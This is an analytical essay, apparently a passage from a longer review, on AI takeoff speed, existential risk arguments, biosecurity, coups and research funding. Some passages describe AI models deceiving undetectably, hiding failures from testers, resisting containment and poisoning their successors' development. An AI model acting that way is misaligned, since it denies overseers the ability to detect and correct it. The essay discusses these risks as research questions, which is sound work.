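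Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice a slow AI catastrophe and stop it. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. But they can't show that the companies would succeed, and a slow catastrophe gives people many more chances to resist than a fast one.

### How much should doubt about an explosion reassure people?

Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to improve quickly enough for a singularity, and argues that this doubt should also reduce concern about extinction, because without rapid improvement it is hard to explain how one system could dominate the world. In *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, Harris applies this argument to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. Longtermists often use AI risk as their main example of a good cause, and the example is weaker to the extent that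 it relies on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument.

Thorstad welcomes attempts like Carlsmith's to argue for existential risk from AI without relying on the singularity, but thinks people who make these arguments have more to prove. If AI becomes powerful slowly, rivals and governments have time to react. If it is less powerful, they have to show that it could destroy humanity at all. Thorstad notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it isn't enough to show that AI could crash markets or misfire missiles. And if the danger is far off, future generations may be richer and better informed when they face it.

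Thorstad's point about power is the strongest of these. Carlsmith partly answers it by arguing that the aftermath of a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but doesn't resist containment, as a power-seeking AI would. This explains why AI could be worse than an ordinary accident of the same initial size, but it doesn't show that AI could defeat everyone. Carlsmith's argument is less vulnerable to the point about rivals because it doesn't require one system to win alone. The point about distance has become much weaker since Thorstad made it, because many forecasters now expect very capable AI within a few years, and a slow takeoff can start just as soon as a fast one.

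How reassuring Thorstad's doubts are depends mainly on how dangerous AI would be without an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if there is an explosion and a 5% chance if there isn't. Someone who thinks an explosion is 50% likely should put the total risk at 12.5%. If Thorstad persuades them that an explosion is only 10% likely, the total falls to 6.5%, which is still alarming. If the risk without an explosion is 0.1% instead of 5%, the same change of mind reduces the total from about 10% to about 2%.

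The dependence can also run the other way. Bales and colleagues point out that an AI might start an intelligence explosion because it wants power and expects a smarter version of itself to get more. They also cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might refuse to improve itself because it couldn't be sure its successor would share its goals. The AI would then face its own alignment problem, and if it couldn't solve it, it might have the same reason for caution as people do.

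### Will today's alignment lessons still apply?

Alignment researchers learn by experimenting on existing models, so the next models must be similar enough for the lessons to carry over. Thorstad warns that today's safety methods may be as irrelevant to future AI as methods designed for rule-based expert systems would be to neural networks. He is worried about distant dangers, but an intelligence explosion could create the same gap in months. Chan and colleagues include entirely new kinds of AI among the advances that automated researchers might make. If AI makes ten years of progress in one year, much of what alignment researchers have learned may not apply to the new systems.

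A slow takeoff would give people time to adjust. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records the view that society could then respond to early signs of human-level AI.

Carlsmith thinks people rely too much on the early failures that a slow takeoff would provide as warnings. Punishing a model for lying may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody can detect. More capable models are also better at working out what their testers want, so visible failures could become rarer even if the underlying problem remained. Some developers may also carry on despite the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which has continued to grow as a problem even though a scientist first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

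A slow takeoff gives alignment researchers more evidence but does not guarantee that anyone will use it well. Researchers could prepare for either a slow or a fast takeoff by testing whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next without adjustment. A method that has to be rebuilt for each generation may be adequate when generations are a year apart, but it will be much less useful when they are a month apart.

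Automation could also interrupt the learning. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they may lose the expertise to notice problems, and that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of its successors. Researchers would then need to check the process that produces new models as well as the models.

### Vaccines, submarines and coups

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the year.

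An intelligence explosion could therefore widen the gap between attackers and defenders in biology. Chan and colleagues add that the order in which AI abilities arrive could make this worse, for example if models become good at designing pathogens before companies have adequate safeguards against misuse. Attackers have slow steps too, since they still have to grow the pathogen, keep it alive and release it, but they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect whole countries.

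The faster AI takeoff might be, the more people should do beforehand on the biosecurity work that AI can't speed up, such as building spare vaccine factories, stockpiling masks and improving the ventilation of public buildings. Masks and clean air are especially useful because they can work against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet.

In research on nuclear war, a sudden technological lead may matter more than the weapons themselves. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack, and submarines help because they are hard to find. As detection has gradually improved, navies have built quieter submarines. If AI suddenly enabled one country to track all its rival's submarines, the rival would have no time to build better ones and might feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals might act first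 to prevent such a lead.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in society that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. To illustrate how such beliefs work, he uses the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. A government that wrongly thought its rival was weeks away from superintelligence could start a war. Forecasts could prevent or cause such a mistake, depending on how good they are.

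Rapid AI progress could also make it easier for a small group to seize power inside a country. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Chan and colleagues expect that if important state functions were automated, a would-be dictator would need fewer people to cooperate. An intelligence explosion could let a company or ministry replace those people before legislators had decided which orders an AI must refuse.

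Chan and colleagues also list reasons these dangers might not arise. If AI abilities spread quickly, a large lead may not last long, and abilities that help defenders more than attackers could make conflict less likely. Researchers who study nuclear war or coups therefore need to know who gets each ability and how soon others catch up, as well as how fast the most advanced AI improves.

### Could superintelligence protect people from everything else?

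An aligned superintelligence might deflect asteroids, stop pandemics and help governments avoid war. If so, delaying AI for the sake of safety would leave people exposed to these dangers for longer.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to measure this downside. It distinguishes "state risks", which accumulate for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from "step risks", which come with a particular event. Nuclear war is a state risk because it could happen in any year. The arrival of superintelligence is a step risk because afterwards people would either have suffered a catastrophe or have a powerful protector.

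The paper's guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by one percentage point. Its estimates for other dangers come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The risks from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add up to about 0.003% a year. On these numbers, delaying superintelligence by a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

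Delay looks less attractive once other new technologies are included. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century. Adding his estimates for other technologies and unforeseen dangers brings the total to about 8%. Spread evenly over a century, this is roughly 0.08 percentage points a year, so a year of delay would still remove about twelve times as much risk as it adds. But if the whole 8% came in the next ten years, each year of delay would add about 0.8 points of risk, nearly as much as the alignment research would remove.

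All of this depends on some generous assumptions. One is that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate every other existential risk, and that whoever controlled it would want to. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might prevent every pandemic and still impose a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Another is that alignment research makes steady progress during a delay. If researchers can't learn much without access to the dangerous systems, a delay will help less.

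The argument also assumes that AI wouldn't affect when the other dangers arrive. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring other powerful technologies forward by years or decades, including atom-by-atom manufacturing. The superintelligence meant to protect people from dangerous inventions might then arrive at the same time as those inventions, or shortly after.

The risk also depends on how people delay AI. If they stop training advanced systems while chips keep getting cheaper, many more groups will be able to afford a superintelligence when the pause ends. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* therefore favors "differential technological development", in which people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. People would then face fewer other dangers while they wait for advanced AI. The case for hurrying is strongest if alignment work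 is nearly finished and engineered pandemics are an immediate threat, but anyone making that case would have to show both.

### Are the field's assumptions too narrow?

In Bostrom's original account, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of production and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that if people lived sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major new technology, this definition would count that as an existential catastrophe, just as it would count extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

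Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be valuable for humans to become, or give way to, enhanced beings. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, which may require an enormous number of people. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future can outweigh almost anything that happens now. Each is a minority view. In one survey Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians.

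These beliefs can affect which remedies researchers recommend. Cremer and Kemp note that in *The Precipice*, Ord called AI the greatest existential risk of the next hundred years but recommended research on aligned AI rather than a delay or a ban. They observe that people in the field are often willing to stop dangerous biology experiments, and suspect that AI is treated differently because it is central to the future those people hope for. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and to give the public more say over which risks to take.

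The criticism applies to some parts of singularity research much more than others. Whether AI can speed up its own development doesn't depend on anyone's moral views, and people who care only about those alive today have plenty of reason to worry about extinction. Moral views matter once researchers decide what to recommend. For example, a permanent ban on superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's original definition, but many people might consider it a good outcome.

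In a forum post about the paper's reception, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer reported that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending the field's funders. Several funders replied that they wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone, and the head of EA Funds, a grant-maker, offered to pay for more of it. These replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but if scholars censor themselves because they expect punishment, the field still loses their criticism.

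Other commenters thought the paper took on too many subjects and often cited a source where it needed an argument. One objected that it hardly engaged with the case for differential technological development and never discussed how to give future generations a vote. These complaints about the proposed remedies are reasonable, but they don't refute the claim that one framework dominated the field. Researchers who attended a workshop in May 2023 conceded in a *statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* that the field still lacked the diversity of methods and perspectives it needed.

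The complaint about remedies now looks weaker than the one about definitions. By 2024, MIRI was campaigning for an international halt to advanced AI development, so people evidently can start from techno-utopian hopes and still conclude that it should stop.

### Where the next dollar should go

Funders often compare causes by scale (how much is at stake), tractability (how much difference extra work would make) and neglect (how little other people are doing).

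| | Scale | Tractability | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity research | Indirect, since it helps only by improving other work or policy | Good for a few measurable questions, poor where companies withhold the data | Few independent researchers, though companies measure their own progress |
| Alignment | Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 this century | Researchers can experiment on current models, but the lessons may not carry over | AI companies pay for some of it, partly because customers want reliable products |
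| Biosecurity | Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century | People already know how to make vaccines, masks and air filters | Governments pay for some of it, but extreme pandemics compete with everyday illness |

Good funding figures are scarce. Cremer and Kemp counted Open Philanthropy's grants up to December 2021 and found $196 million for potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy had therefore spent about twice as much on AI, which Ord considered three times as large a risk, so AI would be slightly more neglected relative to its scale. But these totals are five years old, come from a single donor and include AI work unrelated to extinction. They also don't separate singularity research from alignment, so they can't show which of the two needs additional funding more.

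Singularity research can be worth more than it costs because it can improve how much larger sums are spent. Suppose donors spend $100 million a year on safety, and a $1 million study of takeoff speed helps them choose projects that are 2% more effective on average. The study is then worth as much as $2 million of ordinary safety work. Later studies of the same question are usually worth much less. If the next one also costs $1 million but improves the donors' choices by only 0.5%, it is worth $500,000, and they would do better to spend the money directly on safety work.

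METR's assessment of Anthropic changed several prominent forecasts with only about six months of one person's work. The same amount of work elsewhere wouldn't have produced the same result, because the result depended on access to the company's data. A donor can't simply buy that access, but a government could require it by law.

Extra money for singularity research is most useful when it pays for a measurement that could change a large budget or a law. One example is the set of experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed to test whether shortages of computing power slow AI research. Another general essay on whether a singularity is possible probably wouldn't affect such decisions. Once the promising measurements have funding, someone who expects powerful AI soon should likely prefer to fund alignment, provided that it has good projects to fund.

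Biosecurity has a different advantage in that it depends much less on forecasts about AI. A vaccine factory built for an AI-designed virus would also be useful against a natural one, even if every prediction about the singularity turned out to be wrong. A virologist's work is also useful either way, so a virologist who retrained as an AI forecaster would have to be very good at forecasting to make up for the lost research.
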